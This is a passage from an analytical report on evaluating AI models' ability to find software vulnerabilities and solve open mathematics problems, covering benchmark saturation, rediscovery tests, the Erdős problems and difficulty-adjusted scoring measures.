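Models could also submit only one finding per file in each attempt. They often submitted a suspected flaw other than the target, which counted as a failure even if the flaw was real. They might have included the target if they could have submitted more findings.

Models did better in a later, larger test. *HoF-Bench* (Simecek, Babayeva and colleagues, 2026) used 95 vulnerabilities that AISLE's AI tool had found in eight projects, including curl and OpenSSL. Ten inexpensive models each searched the old versions of the relevant files four times and could report up to five flaws per search. The best model found 65 of the 95, and the ten together missed only 11 when given a short briefing on the code.

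Simecek and colleagues work at AISLE, and their test setup resembles the company's own tools, so the flaws may suit that setup unusually well. The type of program also matters. All six Mythos-linked flaws are in C code. The median model in Simecek and colleagues' test found 31 percent of the C flaws, about the same share as GPT-5.5's two out of six. The two experiments' results therefore differ less than their headline figures suggest.

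In the AISLE test, a single search found on average 68 percent of the flaws that the same model found in four searches. Four searches by four different models found 68 flaws, slightly more than the 65 found in four searches by the best model. This is further evidence that one failed attempt is a poor indication of whether a model can find a flaw.

### Recognising a flaw and finding it

In both rediscovery tests, the models were told which files to examine. Pesoli and colleagues object that this completes much of the search in advance. A model may recognise a flaw when shown the right code, yet need many failed runs to find that code in a large program. They argue that the useful measure is how much time and money a system spends before it makes its first useful finding unaided.

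An experiment with ordinary bugs shows how much hints can matter. *SWE-sweep* (Lieret, Ma and colleagues, 2026) froze 100 software projects, each at a point in its history when many known bugs were present at once, for a total of 4,068 bugs. It asked models to find and repair as many as possible. The best model, GPT-5.6 Sol, repaired 4.7 percent. The next table shows how it did on 20 of the projects when given more information.

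| Information given to GPT-5.6 Sol | Bugs repaired |
|---|---|
| Names of the files to repair | 11.0% |
| File names and line numbers | 19.2% |
| Users' original bug reports | 75.3% |

The model could repair most bugs once someone had described them, so finding them was the main difficulty. It repaired far fewer when given line numbers instead of a description. The unaided rate was also low because the model had to handle all of a project's bugs in one session. When it worked on each bug separately, with the file names and line numbers, its rate doubled to 39.2 percent.

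Rediscovering a flaw in a named file is therefore weak evidence that a model would have made the original discovery. Failure after enough attempts is more informative, because a model that can't recognise a flaw in a file of a few thousand lines is unlikely to find it in a whole operating system. Pesoli and colleagues' objection applies much less to DeepBinary, which also uses an old version of the software but gives no hint beyond the component's name.

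### Answer keys that omit real flaws

Many experiments on old software score a model by whether it finds the flaws that people later repaired. This method is convenient, but it gives no credit for finding flaws that nobody else has found, which is the purpose of a real search.

In *PROBE*, Paina, Müller and colleagues (2026) measured how much a list of known bugs can leave out. They froze 20 projects as they stood on 1 January 2025 and collected 2,457 bugs that the maintainers repaired over the next 18 months. The best run found 20.8 percent of them, and at most 8.1 percent of any run's findings matched the list. A panel drawn from the tested models examined a sample of the rest, which would count as wrong if judged by the list alone, and confirmed 84 percent as real bugs. One of the authors agreed with the panel on 93 percent of the cases that both could decide.

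The models mostly found different bugs from the maintainers. They reported more errors in arithmetic and comparisons, while the maintainers fixed more cases where a program failed to handle some type of input. Even among bugs of the same type, repeated runs of one model, GPT-5.6 Luna, typically overlapped with each other about six times as much as with the maintainers' list. Different models also tended to find the same listed bugs. If Luna had found a bug in all nine runs, another model found it 87 percent of the time, compared with 5 percent if Luna had never found it.

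This agreement matters for live searches because one AI search could deplete the pool for another much more than the rediscovery rates of human finders suggest.

The study also shows why more findings may not mean more flaws. Luna had reported 5,689 distinct findings after five runs and 7,472 after ten. A statistical model with a fixed pool of findings fitted this pattern badly, while one in which rare findings never run out fitted well. But a frozen program has a finite number of bugs, so if new findings kept coming forever, nearly all of the later ones would have to be false. A count that keeps growing on a snapshot can therefore indicate careless reporting, and someone has to check the late findings as strictly as the early ones.

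Paina and colleagues also tried to use the slowdown in repairs to estimate how many bugs the maintainers would eventually repair. Three curves fitted the 18 months about equally well but implied totals of about 13,000, 15,000 and 750,000. The earlier exponential and logarithmic curves for discovery counts had the same problem, and freezing the software doesn't remove it.

A benchmark can score the discovery of unknown flaws without an answer key. *MOBILECYBENCH* (Zhang, Huang and colleagues, 2026) uses 495 automatic checks for 13 Android apps. Each check tests whether an attack has broken one of an app's security rules. One rule for the home-automation app Home Assistant is that only the app should be able to tell its server where the phone is, because the server may unlock the front door when the phone arrives. One model forged the location through a flaw that nobody had reported, and the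 check detected the forgery.

Together, the five systems in that test found 19 distinct vulnerabilities, including four that all five found. Each run could submit only one attack, so a system had no reason to look for harder flaws once it had found an easy one. Three vulnerabilities accounted for 57 of the 124 successful runs. Such a test shows whether a system can break into an app at all, but gives little information about how many flaws it could find. DeepBinary avoids this problem by having systems look for every distinct crash within a long budget.

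### When the fixes are in the training data

As a software snapshot ages, the flaws in it become public. A model trained after Microsoft released a fix may have had a description of the flaw in its training data, and could recall the flaw instead of discovering it. Tests on an old snapshot can therefore overstate the ability of later models, whereas depletion in live searches tends to make their ability look lower than it is.

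Kim and colleagues compared the date of each fix with the date when each model's training data ended, or with its release date if the company had not published a cutoff. They flagged 27 of the 248 findings (11 percent) as possibly learned from a public update. Removing all 27 changes only the order of Kimi and DeepSeek. A model may not have used a fix that was available, so 27 is closer to an upper limit than an estimate. But the flag covers only published updates, and a model could also have read about a flaw elsewhere.

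The researchers also checked whether models were more likely to find flaws fixed before the cutoff, and found no clear difference. The odds of a match after the cutoff were 0.92 times the odds before it, with a 95 percent confidence interval of 0.46 to 1.83, so memory could still have roughly doubled the odds for flaws fixed before the cutoff.

Paina and colleagues used a related test. If a model's training data included only the earlier repairs from their 18-month period, the model should have found more of the bugs repaired early than of those repaired later. They detected no such difference in any model. However, the test can't detect memorization in a model trained on all the repairs, and three of the models were released after the period ended and have no published training cutoff.

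An evaluator can reduce the problem by switching to a newer snapshot, as DeepBinary allows. The newer version lacks the flaws that people have fixed since the old one, so scores from the old version don't apply to it. For example, Sol's score of 116 on the December version could not be compared with a new model's score on the September version, and someone would have to run Sol again on the September version.

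### Seeded flaws

Researchers can also insert the flaws themselves. They then know exactly how many there are, and a new set can't be in any model's training data. *Beyond Single Bugs* (2025) used files with one, three, five or nine vulnerabilities. Qwen2.5-72B found 91 percent of them in files with one, 55 percent in files with three and 39 percent in files with nine. Tripling the number of flaws from three to nine only about doubled the number it found, from 1.6 to 3.5 per file.

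Most calculations in the earlier sections assume that a searcher finds a fixed share of similar flaws, however many are present. That assumption fails for a model that stops after a few finds. Cutting the pool from nine flaws to three would lower such a model's count by about half instead of two thirds, so an evaluator who corrected for a two-thirds loss would overrate it. This may not apply to systems that search until they have used up a large budget.

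Artificial flaws may also differ from real ones in how hard they are for different models. *Evaluating LLMs for One-Shot Patching of Real and Artificial Vulnerabilities* (2025) found that 14 models agreed far less about which artificial vulnerabilities they could repair than about which real ones. The experiment tested repair rather than discovery, but if discovery follows the same pattern, two models would overlap less on seeded flaws than on real ones, and a pool estimate based on the seeded overlap would be too high.

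## Benchmarks with a fixed set of problems

A benchmark is a standard set of problems for comparing AI models. Like a frozen snapshot of software, it is the same for every model, so one model's success doesn't reduce the number of problems the next can solve. A solved problem stays in the benchmark, but it no longer distinguishes strong models once they can all solve it. A list of open problems, such as unproved conjectures in mathematics, is more like patched software. When someone publishes a solution, the problem is removed, which leaves a harder list for the next model. A much better model may therefore score only slightly higher than its predecessor on an ordinary benchmark, and may even score lower on a list of open problems.

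### Scores near 100 percent

Suppose two models take a test of 100 problems and score 95 and 97 percent. If p is a model's score and n is the number of problems, the standard error of the score (the typical size of the chance error) is

√(p(1 − p)/n)

This gives standard errors of 2.2 percentage points for the first model and 1.7 for the second. The standard error of the difference is about 2.8 points, more than the 2-point difference. A difference this small would reach the usual threshold for statistical significance only on a test of at least about 740 problems.

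Because both models faced the same problems, an evaluator can also look at the problems that only one model solved. The clearest possible case for the second model is that it solves everything the first one solves, plus two more problems. But when two equally good models differ on two problems, the same model solves both of them half the time.

Faulty problems lower the highest score a model can reach without memorising the answer key. If the key is wrong for three of 100 problems, a model that solves every problem correctly scores 97, and a model that scores 99 may have memorised the key. In *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026) studied 60 language-model benchmarks and found that 40 had documented defects, such as wrong answers, ambiguous questions or test items that had leaked into training data. They also cite OpenAI's finding that in SWE-bench Verified, a test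 of software repair, many of the tasks models fail most often have checks that reject correct solutions. Scores on such a test can level off while models are still improving.

### Ability and difficulty on one scale

Item response theory, which psychologists and statisticians developed for school and aptitude tests, uses each answer as evidence about both the test-taker and the problem. In its simplest version, named after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch, each model has an ability θ and each problem a difficulty b, measured on the same scale. The chance that the model solves the problem is

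p = 1 / (1 + exp(−(θ − b)))

A model whose ability equals the problem's difficulty solves it half the time. If its ability is one unit higher, it solves it 73 percent of the time, and if three units higher, 95 percent. The amount that one answer adds to our knowledge of θ, called its information, is

p(1 − p)

Information is greatest when p is one half and falls to zero as p approaches 0 or 1. The next table shows how many equally hard problems a test needs to measure ability as precisely as 100 problems that the model solves half the time.

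| Chance of solving each problem | Information per problem | Problems needed |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 0.25 | 100 |
| 80% | 0.16 | 156 |
| 95% | 0.048 | 526 |
| 97% | 0.029 | 859 |
| 99% | 0.010 | 2,525 |

If the problems are equally hard, scores of 95 and 97 percent correspond to abilities about 0.53 units apart. On 100 harder problems, which the two models solve about half the time, the same gap in ability would produce scores of about 43 and 57 percent. The standard error of the difference would rise from 2.8 to 7 points, but the difference itself would rise from 2 to 13 points, which is nearly statistically significant. Two models that look the same on an old test may therefore differ a good deal on harder problems.

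The Rasch formula assumes that all problems separate strong models from weak ones equally well. A common extension multiplies θ − b by a slope that varies by problem. If a problem's slope is close to zero or negative, strong models do no better on it than weak ones, which often means the answer key is wrong.

### How many benchmarks have saturated

A benchmark is saturated when it no longer separates the strongest models because they solve nearly everything in it. Akhtar and colleagues measured this with an index based on the gap between the best and fifth-best scores:

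index = exp(−(gap / standard error of the gap)²)

The index approaches 1 when the gap is small compared with the chance error. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 were highly saturated, with an index of at least 0.7.

That number depends on how the standard error is calculated. The benchmarks range from a few dozen problems to several hundred thousand, so Akhtar and colleagues replaced n, the number of problems, with its square root to stop the largest benchmarks from dominating. A test of 100 problems then counts as if it had 10. If the best model scores 97 percent on that test and the fifth-best scores 95, the index is 0.95, in their highest class. With the ordinary standard error it would be 0.59, which they class as moderate. When they used the ordinary standard error for all 60 benchmarks, only 18 percent stayed in the same class, although the order of the benchmarks changed little. The study is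 therefore better evidence about which benchmarks are most saturated than about how many are.

Among benchmarks less than two years old, 43 percent were highly saturated, compared with 55 percent of those more than five years old. That difference could be due to chance, but age and size were the two most consistent predictors of saturation when the researchers considered all the factors together. Larger tests were less saturated, partly because the formula gives a lower index to tests with a smaller standard error. Keeping the test problems secret made no clear difference, but only four of the 60 benchmarks had secret problems.

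The index can also be high when the best models all do badly. Akhtar and colleagues call this stagnation and point out that later advances may separate the models again.

According to Kim and colleagues, Anthropic has dropped the computer security benchmark CyberGym from its system card (the report it publishes on a model's tests) because it was saturated. In CyberGym, a model gets information about a publicly disclosed flaw and has to reproduce it. Models can score high on this task without having mastered discovery. When Kim and colleagues tested models on frozen software without hints, GPT-6 Sol found 116 flaws and Grok 4.7 found 25. CyberGym also led to the discovery of 34 new flaws, which a score for reproducing old ones doesn't include.

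### Repeated attempts at the same problems

A test can also approach its ceiling because a model gets more attempts. If a model has a chance p of solving a problem in one attempt, the chance that the problem is still unsolved after k independent attempts is

(1 − p)^k ≈ exp(−pk)

The chance that any one problem remains unsolved falls exponentially with the number of attempts. The unsolved share of a whole test usually falls much more slowly, because the easy problems are solved first. The next table compares two invented tests on which a single attempt solves half the problems on average.

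| Attempts per problem | Unsolved if every chance is 50% | Unsolved if chances are spread evenly from 0 to 100% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 50% |
| 3 | 12.5% | 25% |
| 9 | 0.2% | 10% |
| 99 | Almost none | 1% |

In the last column, the unsolved share is 1/(k + 1), which is close to a power law, so ten times as many attempts leave about a tenth as many problems unsolved. The same effect occurs in Littlewood's model of unequal software flaws, although solved benchmark problems stay in the test.

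Bradley Brown and colleagues measured such curves in *Large Language Monkeys* in 2024. On SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 software repair tasks, one of DeepSeek's models solved 15.9 percent of the tasks with one attempt at each and 56 percent with 250 attempts at each. If every task had been equally hard, ten attempts at each would have solved 82 percent. Brown and colleagues also found that, for several models and tests, the logarithm of the share solved follows a power law in the number of attempts. When few problems are left, the unsolved share follows almost the same power law.

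In *How Do Large Language Monkeys Get Their Power (Laws)?* (2025), Rylan Schaeffer and colleagues explained the pattern by showing that exponential curves for single problems add up to a power law if enough problems have a very small chance of success. If the number of problems with a chance near p is proportional to p^(β − 1) when p is small, the share still unsolved after k attempts falls as k^(−β). The exponent β therefore depends on the hardest problems. Short experiments reveal least about these problems, because a model that fails one ten times could have a one-in-a-hundred chance of solving it or no chance at all.

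These curves matter for comparing models because a weaker model with 100 attempts can easily outscore a stronger one with a single attempt. They require a reliable way to recognise a correct answer among many wrong ones. In mathematics, one option is Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof.

### The Erdős problems

The mathematician Paul Erdős, who died in 1996, posed thousands of problems. In 2023 Thomas Bloom, now at the University of Manchester, began to collect them on a website, and AI developers have since adopted the collection as an informal benchmark. In August 2026 it contained 565 solved problems and 652 open ones, according to Quanta Magazine's *Why the Legendary Erdős Problems Are Falling to AI*. Bloom had expected the easy problems to be solved first even without AI. He hoped modern techniques would solve the obscure ones and leave "a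 core of interesting, difficult problems".

AI models began with easy Erdős problems. In January 2026, GPT-5.2 Pro solved problem 728, which *Notes on Generative AI for Mathematical Research* (2026) describes as minor and within reach of known methods. In *FrontierMath Erdős*, Adamczewski and Bloom (2026) write that many of the problems AI has solved were obscure ones that mathematicians had forgotten until the Erdős Problems website made them popular. An obscure problem may stay open for decades because nobody tries it, so its age is weak evidence of its difficulty.

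The order was not strict, however. In April, Bloom published a list of the ten best Erdős problems, partly to answer people who thought all Erdős problems were trivial because AI had solved some "much easier" ones. He explains in *Remarks on the disproof of the unit distance conjecture* (2026) that he expected AI to make progress on a couple of the ten eventually. An OpenAI model disproved one of them, the unit distance conjecture, a month after he published the list.

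Some problems on the list were listed as open only because nobody had noticed an existing solution. On Christmas Day 2025, Kevin Barreto, a Cambridge undergraduate, posted an AI proof of problem 333, and within hours another user pointed out that Erdős had settled it in a 1977 paper. Problem 397 had appeared on a 2012 Chinese selection test for the International Mathematical Olympiad. When a team led by Google DeepMind ran its Gemini model on 700 problems listed as open, the model solved four and found forgotten solutions to nine others. A count of problems that AI has moved from "open" to "solved" can therefore include many whose solutions were already in the literature.

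Volunteers keep a public record in which they try to separate these kinds of contribution. *From Solvers to Research* (2026) gives two counts for each category, using data up to 30 June 2026.

| Contribution | Lower count | Higher count |
|---|---|---|
| AI with little human help, no comparable earlier work identified | 57 | 61 |
| AI with little human help, comparable earlier work identified afterwards | 24 | 25 |
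| AI with little human help, building on known work | 37 | 38 |
| Substantial human–AI collaboration | 116 | 132 |
| AI search for earlier work | 77 | 84 |

By the lower counts, AI made 81 contributions without relying on earlier work known at the time, but people later found comparable work for 24 of them. That leaves 57, and the number could fall as people search further. The contributions also vary in kind, and not all are complete solutions.

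The rule for counting solutions matters here as much as it does for software flaws. In May, another DeepMind team reported that its system had solved 9 of 353 open Erdős problems. Adamczewski and Bloom point out that the nine results were formal statements from seven problems, and that some were parts or variants of a problem. Only four of the seven problems were unambiguously solved.

### A list that shrinks and grows

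*Erdős problems in the AI era*, a personal tracking site, records changes in the list since September 2025. By 17 October 2026, the list's editors had marked 177 problems as resolved and added about 176 unsolved ones. The number unresolved went from 640 to 645, but that total doesn't show that the problems on the list had changed and probably become harder.

The monthly numbers are just as hard to interpret. The editors marked 28 problems as resolved in January, 19 in May, 3 in June and 14 in September. AI models improved greatly over those months, so the lack of a rising trend suggests that the easier problems were running out. But the site doesn't separate AI solutions from human ones, and people have changed what they work on. Noga Alon of Princeton, who has solved a few dozen Erdős problems, told Quanta Magazine that there was no point in continuing once AI had started to solve them.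 The mathematician Terence Tao, who had been one of the site's most active contributors, has also stepped away from it.

The records also lag behind the discoveries. OpenAI published solutions to many of the hardest problems on 6 October, yet on 17 October the tracking site still showed no problems resolved that month.

### Sixty-eight hard problems

Bloom has criticised using the whole website as a benchmark because its problems vary in difficulty, importance and the effort people have already spent on them. With Tom Adamczewski of Epoch AI, he built a benchmark that avoids some of this variation. From the 652 open problems, he chose the ones that seemed hardest and most interesting, and required that a human solution to any of them would deserve a paper in a high-level journal. The benchmark contains 68 conjectures, each written in Lean, which a model must prove or disprove.

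Earlier benchmarks of open problems asked for objects that a computer can check, such as a particular graph. Sometimes no such object exists, so nobody knows what a perfect score would be. One such benchmark, *FrontierMath: Open Problems*, estimates that 10 to 40 percent of its problems can't be solved in the required form. Accepting a disproof as a solution removes most of this difficulty.

Adamczewski and Bloom gave five models one attempt at each conjecture, with a limit of $300 and 72 hours. An early version of GPT-6 Astra solved two. The other four (two older OpenAI models and two versions of Claude Fable) solved none. Under the Rasch formula, a score near 0 percent gives as little information about ability as one near 100 percent. Akhtar and colleagues' index for these five scores would be 0.78, which would make the benchmark "highly saturated" even though 66 of its 68 conjectures are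 unsolved.

The researchers then made further attempts with Astra, some with larger budgets or different setups.

| Problem | Attempts that succeeded | Cost of each success |
|---|---|---|
| 74 | 6 of 6 | $47 to $271 |
| 126 | 4 of 4 | $154 to $249 |
| 1 | 2 of 4 | $405 and $1,384 |
| 548 | 1 of 3 | $363 |
| 571 | 1 of 3 | $617 |

Astra solved both problems on every attempt, so its two successes in the official run were not luck. After a first look, Adamczewski and Bloom think that its six disproofs of problem 74 contain three distinct arguments. The budget can matter a lot, since with a limit of $100 Astra would have succeeded in only two of those six attempts.

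More attempts solved more conjectures, but the cost per solution rose rapidly. The official run cost about $20,000 for two solutions, and all the attempts together cost over $220,000 for five. Astra also made 172 attempts at 56 of the other conjectures and solved none. Its average chance of success on those was therefore probably below 2 percent per attempt, so one more attempt at each would be expected to solve at most one.

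That estimate applies only to Astra in these setups. By 29 October, people and AI systems had solved 17 of the 68, according to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026). Many of the solutions came from an unreleased OpenAI model. Bloom estimates that AI had solved only three to five Erdős problems of this calibre before August, so progress on hard problems sped up while the list's overall count of solutions showed no clear rise.

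### When a solved problem leaves the benchmark

Unlike a software patch, a published proof leaves the problem available as a fair test for any model that hasn't seen the solution. In Adamczewski and Bloom's test, models have no internet access and can consult only papers from 2022 or earlier. The models that Epoch AI had evaluated by late October had no training data from after June, so all 68 conjectures were still new to them.

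Later models may have learned the published proofs. Adamczewski and Bloom suggest leaving out conjectures solved before a model's training data ends and comparing all models on the rest. This prevents a model from scoring by recalling a proof, but it's unfair to older models. If evaluators drop the 17 solved conjectures, Astra scores zero on the remaining 51, because the five it solved are among the 17. A new model that solved one of the 51 would rank above Astra, even if it couldn't have solved any of those five without the published proofs.

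*OpenFrontiers* (2026) keeps solved problems in use for as long as possible. One of its two sets contains 110 problems with recent solutions, and for 76 of them the evidence of a solution dates from after June 2026. Models trained before then can be tested on those 76 as if they were still open. The published solutions to 55 of the 110 credit an AI system with the main mathematical idea, and OpenAI's models account for 46 of those. The benchmark excludes problems that a model's own predecessors solved. An OpenAI model may therefore face far fewer problems than its competitors, and probably a different mix, so their raw percentages won't be comparable. The other set contains 90 open problems, 64 of them new since the previous version, so scores on the two versions aren't comparable either.

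The First Proof project instead uses a new test each time. Mathematicians contribute research problems that they have solved but never published, so every problem is known to be solvable and no model can have read the answer. *Mathematics in the age of AI* (Tao, 2026) reports that at least one of four AI systems produced an acceptable proof for seven of the ten problems in the second batch, at a cost of tens to hundreds of dollars per problem. But each batch can be used only once, and a lower score on the next one could simply mean that its problems were harder.

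### Announced solutions without a common list

Most news of AI solutions comes from outside such tests. Tao observes that "successes are announced and failures are not", and that companies often leave out the number of attempts, the computing cost and the amount of human help. Readers can't calculate a success rate without knowing how many attempts failed.

OpenAI disclosed more than usual in October. It gave a model about 4,000 problems and published 372 groups of results, a rate of about 9 percent. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that 63 percent of the 372 were full solutions and another 27 percent settled special cases. Counting only full solutions lowers the rate to about 6 percent.

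Leech and colleagues contrast the 9 percent with a rate of 45 percent in an earlier OpenAI announcement. The two sets of problems may have differed in difficulty, so the lower rate is not evidence that the model had become worse. The 372 results include 90 of the 500 open problems that AI systems had ranked as the most important in mathematics, so the results were not limited to easy problems.

The computing figure has a similar gap. OpenAI's *Sharing AI progress in mathematics* states that the average result took about as much computing as three hours of ChatGPT Pro. Because that average is for results, it seems to leave out the computing spent on the roughly 3,600 problems that produced none.

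### Linking one test to the next

When a test saturates, evaluators can move to a harder one and still compare old and new models, provided that some models have taken both tests. Epoch AI's Capabilities Index works this way. Anson Ho and colleagues set out the method in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* in 2025. It applies a formula like Rasch's to whole benchmarks instead of single problems:

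expected score = 1 / (1 + exp(−α(C − D)))

C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α describes how sharply scores on that benchmark rise with capability. A computer finds the values that best fit all the known scores together.

An invented example with three models shows how the link works. Each test has 100 problems, and both slopes are 1.

| | Old test | New test |
|---|---|---|
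| Model A | 50% | Not tested |
| Model B | 95% | 10% |
| Model C | Not tested | 50% |

B is 2.9 units above A on the old test, and C is 2.2 units above B on the new test. C is therefore about 5.1 units above A, although A and C never took the same test.

The comparison depends on model B, which is close to the ceiling on one test and close to the floor on the other. Because of chance alone, the true gap between A and C could be anywhere from 3.9 to 6.4 units. If three of the old test's problems have wrong answers in the key, B solved 95 of the 97 valid problems, and the estimated gap grows to 6.0. Adding more models that score in the middle range on both tests strengthens the link between the tests. If every model that has taken the new test scores 100 percent on the old one, the scores give only a lower limit on the gap.

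Linking also assumes that both tests measure the same ability. Of the seven models in Kim and colleagues' Windows test, DeepSeek V4.1 Flash had the highest reported score on the coding benchmark DeepSWE. It found 19 flaws in Windows, while GPT-6 Sol found 116. A scale that linked the two tests through a single ability would fit at least one of these models badly. If B had memorised part of the old test during training, its score of 95 percent would be too high, and the link would also overstate C's lead over A.

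A list of open problems doesn't fit the formula if evaluators treat it as one benchmark, because D must stay the same. Each published solution makes the remaining problems harder on average, and each new problem changes the average difficulty again. A model that scores 5 percent on the list in October may be more capable than one that scored 10 percent in January, and the index could rank them correctly only if it accounted for the difficulty of the removed problems.

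## Measures that adjust for difficulty and earlier searches

At least five measures can correct a discovery count for earlier searches, the difficulty of the finds, or both. Recall on a frozen snapshot is well established, while the other four are proposals built from older ideas. The measures capture different things, so the same two tools can differ by a factor of 1.4 on one measure and 3.4 on another, even when both are calculated correctly.

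Another invented example shows how the measures compare. A program has 100 flaws, with 50 easy to find, 30 medium and 20 hard. In one search, tool A finds 90 percent of the easy flaws, 30 percent of the medium ones and 5 percent of the hard ones. Tool B finds 98, 70 and 30 percent. Within each class, each tool finds flaws at random, so the flaws A misses are no harder for B than the ones A finds. A searches first, the maintainers repair every flaw it found, and then B searches.

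| | Easy | Medium | Hard | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| In the program at the start | 50 | 30 | 20 | 100 |
| A finds | 45 | 9 | 1 | 55 |
| Left after repairs | 5 | 21 | 19 | 45 |
| B then finds | 4.9 | 14.7 | 5.7 | 25.3 |
| A would find if it searched again instead | 4.5 | 6.3 | 1.0 | 11.8 |
| B would have found at the start | 49 | 21 | 6 | 76 |

The published counts would be 55 for A and 25 for B, although B is better at finding every kind of flaw.

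### Recall on a frozen snapshot

If both tools search the unrepaired program with equal effort, an evaluator can compare their recall:

recall = listed flaws that the tool found / all listed flaws in the snapshot

Recall is the share of flaws in one version of a program that a tool finds within a set budget. Tool A's recall is 55 percent and tool B's is 76 percent, a ratio of 1.4. Comparing them this way requires a fixed version of the program, a list of its flaws and the same budget for each tool.

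Real lists of known flaws are incomplete, and short ones can mislead. *The History Is the Detector* (Wu, Eykholt and colleagues, 2026) tested five setups on an old version of wolfSSL, an encryption library. It first used a list of nine flaws that Anthropic had disclosed, and the setups from Anthropic and Visa found none of them. A score of zero out of nine is compatible with a true recall of up to about a third. The paper then extended the list to 64 flaws that wolfSSL's makers had disclosed in three later releases. Of these, Anthropic's setup had found 15, Visa's 3, OpenAI's 22, and the better version of the researchers' own system 33. Each setup ran with its own default settings, so the test compares complete systems rather than models at equal effort.

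Equal effort is hard to define. In the Windows test by Kim and colleagues, different models came out ahead per token and per dollar. Wu and colleagues had several models judge the same 8,115 suspicious places in Pillow, an image-handling library. One run of GPT-5.5 flagged 127 places and cost about $900. A run of the much smaller gpt-5-mini flagged 134 on average and cost $161. Five runs of the small model together flagged about 208 places and still cost less than one run of GPT-5.5. The small model was 6 percent ahead per run, but at least 64 percent ahead for the same money. Nobody has confirmed most of these places as vulnerabilities, so the comparison shows only how much the unit of effort matters.

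A tool can raise its recall by reporting more. In a test on 20 frozen projects, Paina and colleagues found a correlation of 0.94 between recall and the number of reports. The combined reports from five runs of one model, Muse Spark 1.3, reached a recall of 26.7 percent, higher than any single run of any model. But of the Muse Spark reports that a panel of judges could decide on, only 71 percent were real bugs, compared with 95 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. So evaluators should fix the budget in advance and publish the share of false reports beside the recall. They should also check the list of bugs used to measure recall. Paina and colleagues rejected 12 of the 100 listed bugs they examined by hand, so even a perfect tool might not reach 100 percent.

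Recall on a snapshot also loses its meaning as the flaws become public. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) explains that designers of human tests have the same problem when candidates share questions, so they limit how often each question appears.

### The ratio to a rerun control

Maintainers who don't want to leave flaws unrepaired for a test can run the old tool again beside the new one, on the current version and with equal effort:

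rerun ratio = new tool's finds / old tool's finds in the same code

In the example, this ratio is 25.3 / 11.8, or about 2.2. The evaluator needs access to the old tool and two copies of the current code, but no list of flaws or estimate of how many remain. The ratio measures how much more the new tool finds in the current code than the old tool does.

It applies only to that state of the code. The same two tools have a ratio of 1.4 on the fresh program, because most of the flaws A finds there are easy, and B can't do much better than 90 percent on those. As further searches remove the easy and medium flaws, the ratio rises towards 6, which is B's advantage on hard flaws alone. A company could therefore make a new model look better by testing it on heavily searched code, without saying anything false. It could also give the old tool a smaller budget, or a harness that its engineers had tuned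 for the new one.

The ratio is undefined if the old tool finds the same flaws every time. Suppose A's 90 percent means that it always finds the same 45 easy flaws and never the other five, and likewise for the other classes. Its rerun then finds nothing, because the maintainers have already repaired everything it can find. The ratio becomes 25 divided by zero, although B would still lead by only 76 to 55 on the original version.

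Repeated runs of real tools fall between complete repetition and complete independence. Wu and colleagues scanned Pillow ten times with identical settings. Each run flagged between 125 and 147 places, and all ten flagged the same 56. A second run added about 32 new places to the 134 from the first, or 24 percent. A's rerun in the example adds 21 percent, which is realistic for a tool of that kind. Two models that Paina and colleagues ran repeatedly were less consistent, with about 40 percent of one run's findings missing from another.

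*Snyk VulnBench JS 1.0* (2026), a study by Snyk, which sells a code scanner, found that models repeated their findings much more consistently when Snyk's scanner had also made them. Of these shared findings, 134 of 158 appeared in all five runs of the same model, compared with only 14 percent of the models' other reports. Some of those other reports may be real flaws that Snyk's scanner misses, but many could be errors. If so, an unchecked rerun would seem to find many new flaws when most of its new reports were false, and the new tool's ratio would be too low.

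An evaluator can test whether the old tool repeats its findings by running it twice on the original version, before any repairs. If the second run finds almost nothing new, the rerun ratio will be useless, and a frozen snapshot is the better choice.

### Yield among flaws that others missed

Some searches are over before anyone thinks of a control. An evaluator can still look at the flaws that survived particular earlier searchers and ask how many the new tool found:

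survivor yield = survivors the new tool found / all known survivors

The survivors are flaws that were in the code during the earlier searches but went undetected. In the example, B's yield among the flaws that survived A is 25 out of 45, or 56 percent. A second search by A would have yielded 26 percent. The measure shows how well a tool finds flaws that earlier searches missed. It requires a record of when each flaw entered the code, who had searched before, and what people found later.

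Nobody knows how many survivors a real program has. If B's search is the only one after A's, the known survivors are just the flaws B found, so B's yield is 100 percent however weak B is. The evaluator should therefore judge B only on survivors that someone else found. If a third tool searches the same version and finds 20 flaws that A missed, and B found 14 of them, B's yield is 70 percent. That figure would still be too high if both tools tend to find the same easier survivors, as they would in the example.

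The curl record allows a rough calculation of this kind. By October 2026, people had found 45 other vulnerabilities in the version that Mythos scanned in May, so the scan found 1 of 46 known flaws, or about 2 percent. That share is low, but ranking Mythos would require the same figure for one scan by another tool. In the Windows test, Kim and colleagues had a longer independent list, the 228 flaws that Microsoft repaired over the following nine months. Those repairs blocked GPT-6 Sol's crash programs in 37 cases, a yield of about 16 percent.

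This measure is easy to abuse by citing impressive earlier searches that missed the flaw. A flaw may have survived ten years of fuzzing only because no fuzzer ever reached that part of the code. Earlier searches are evidence of difficulty only if they covered the code in question and could detect that type of flaw.

### Weighting the rare finds

An evaluator can also give each find a weight according to how rarely other tools find it. This takes a reference panel, meaning a fixed set of tools that have all searched the same snapshot many times. If r is the share of the panel's runs that found a flaw, the score of a new tool is

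sum of −log₂(r) over all the flaws it found

A flaw counts for 1 bit if half the panel's runs found it, 2 bits if a quarter did, and 0 bits if every run did. If the finds are independent, the sum of the bits for the flaws on the new tool's list measures how unlikely a single panel run was to find all of them, with each extra bit halving that chance.

Suppose A is the whole panel and has run often enough for its rates to be known. An easy flaw is then worth 0.15 bits, a medium one 1.74 and a hard one 4.32. A's 55 finds total about 27 bits. B's 25 finds from the depleted program total about 51 bits, because they include nearly six hard flaws, each worth as much as 28 easy ones. B would have scored about 70 bits on the fresh program.

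*Artificiality's First Exam* (2026) notes that bits are an unusual unit for measuring intelligence, outside one branch of information theory. A tool with twice the score isn't twice as able in any ordinary sense. The score also grows with effort, so scores are comparable only between searches with equal budgets.

A flaw that the panel never found has a rate of zero and would be worth infinitely many bits. One common fix is to add half a find and one run, so that k finds in n runs give a rate of (k + ½)/(n + 1). The flaw is then worth 4.5 bits if the panel made ten runs and 7.7 bits if it made a hundred. Scores are therefore comparable only if they are based on the same number of panel runs.

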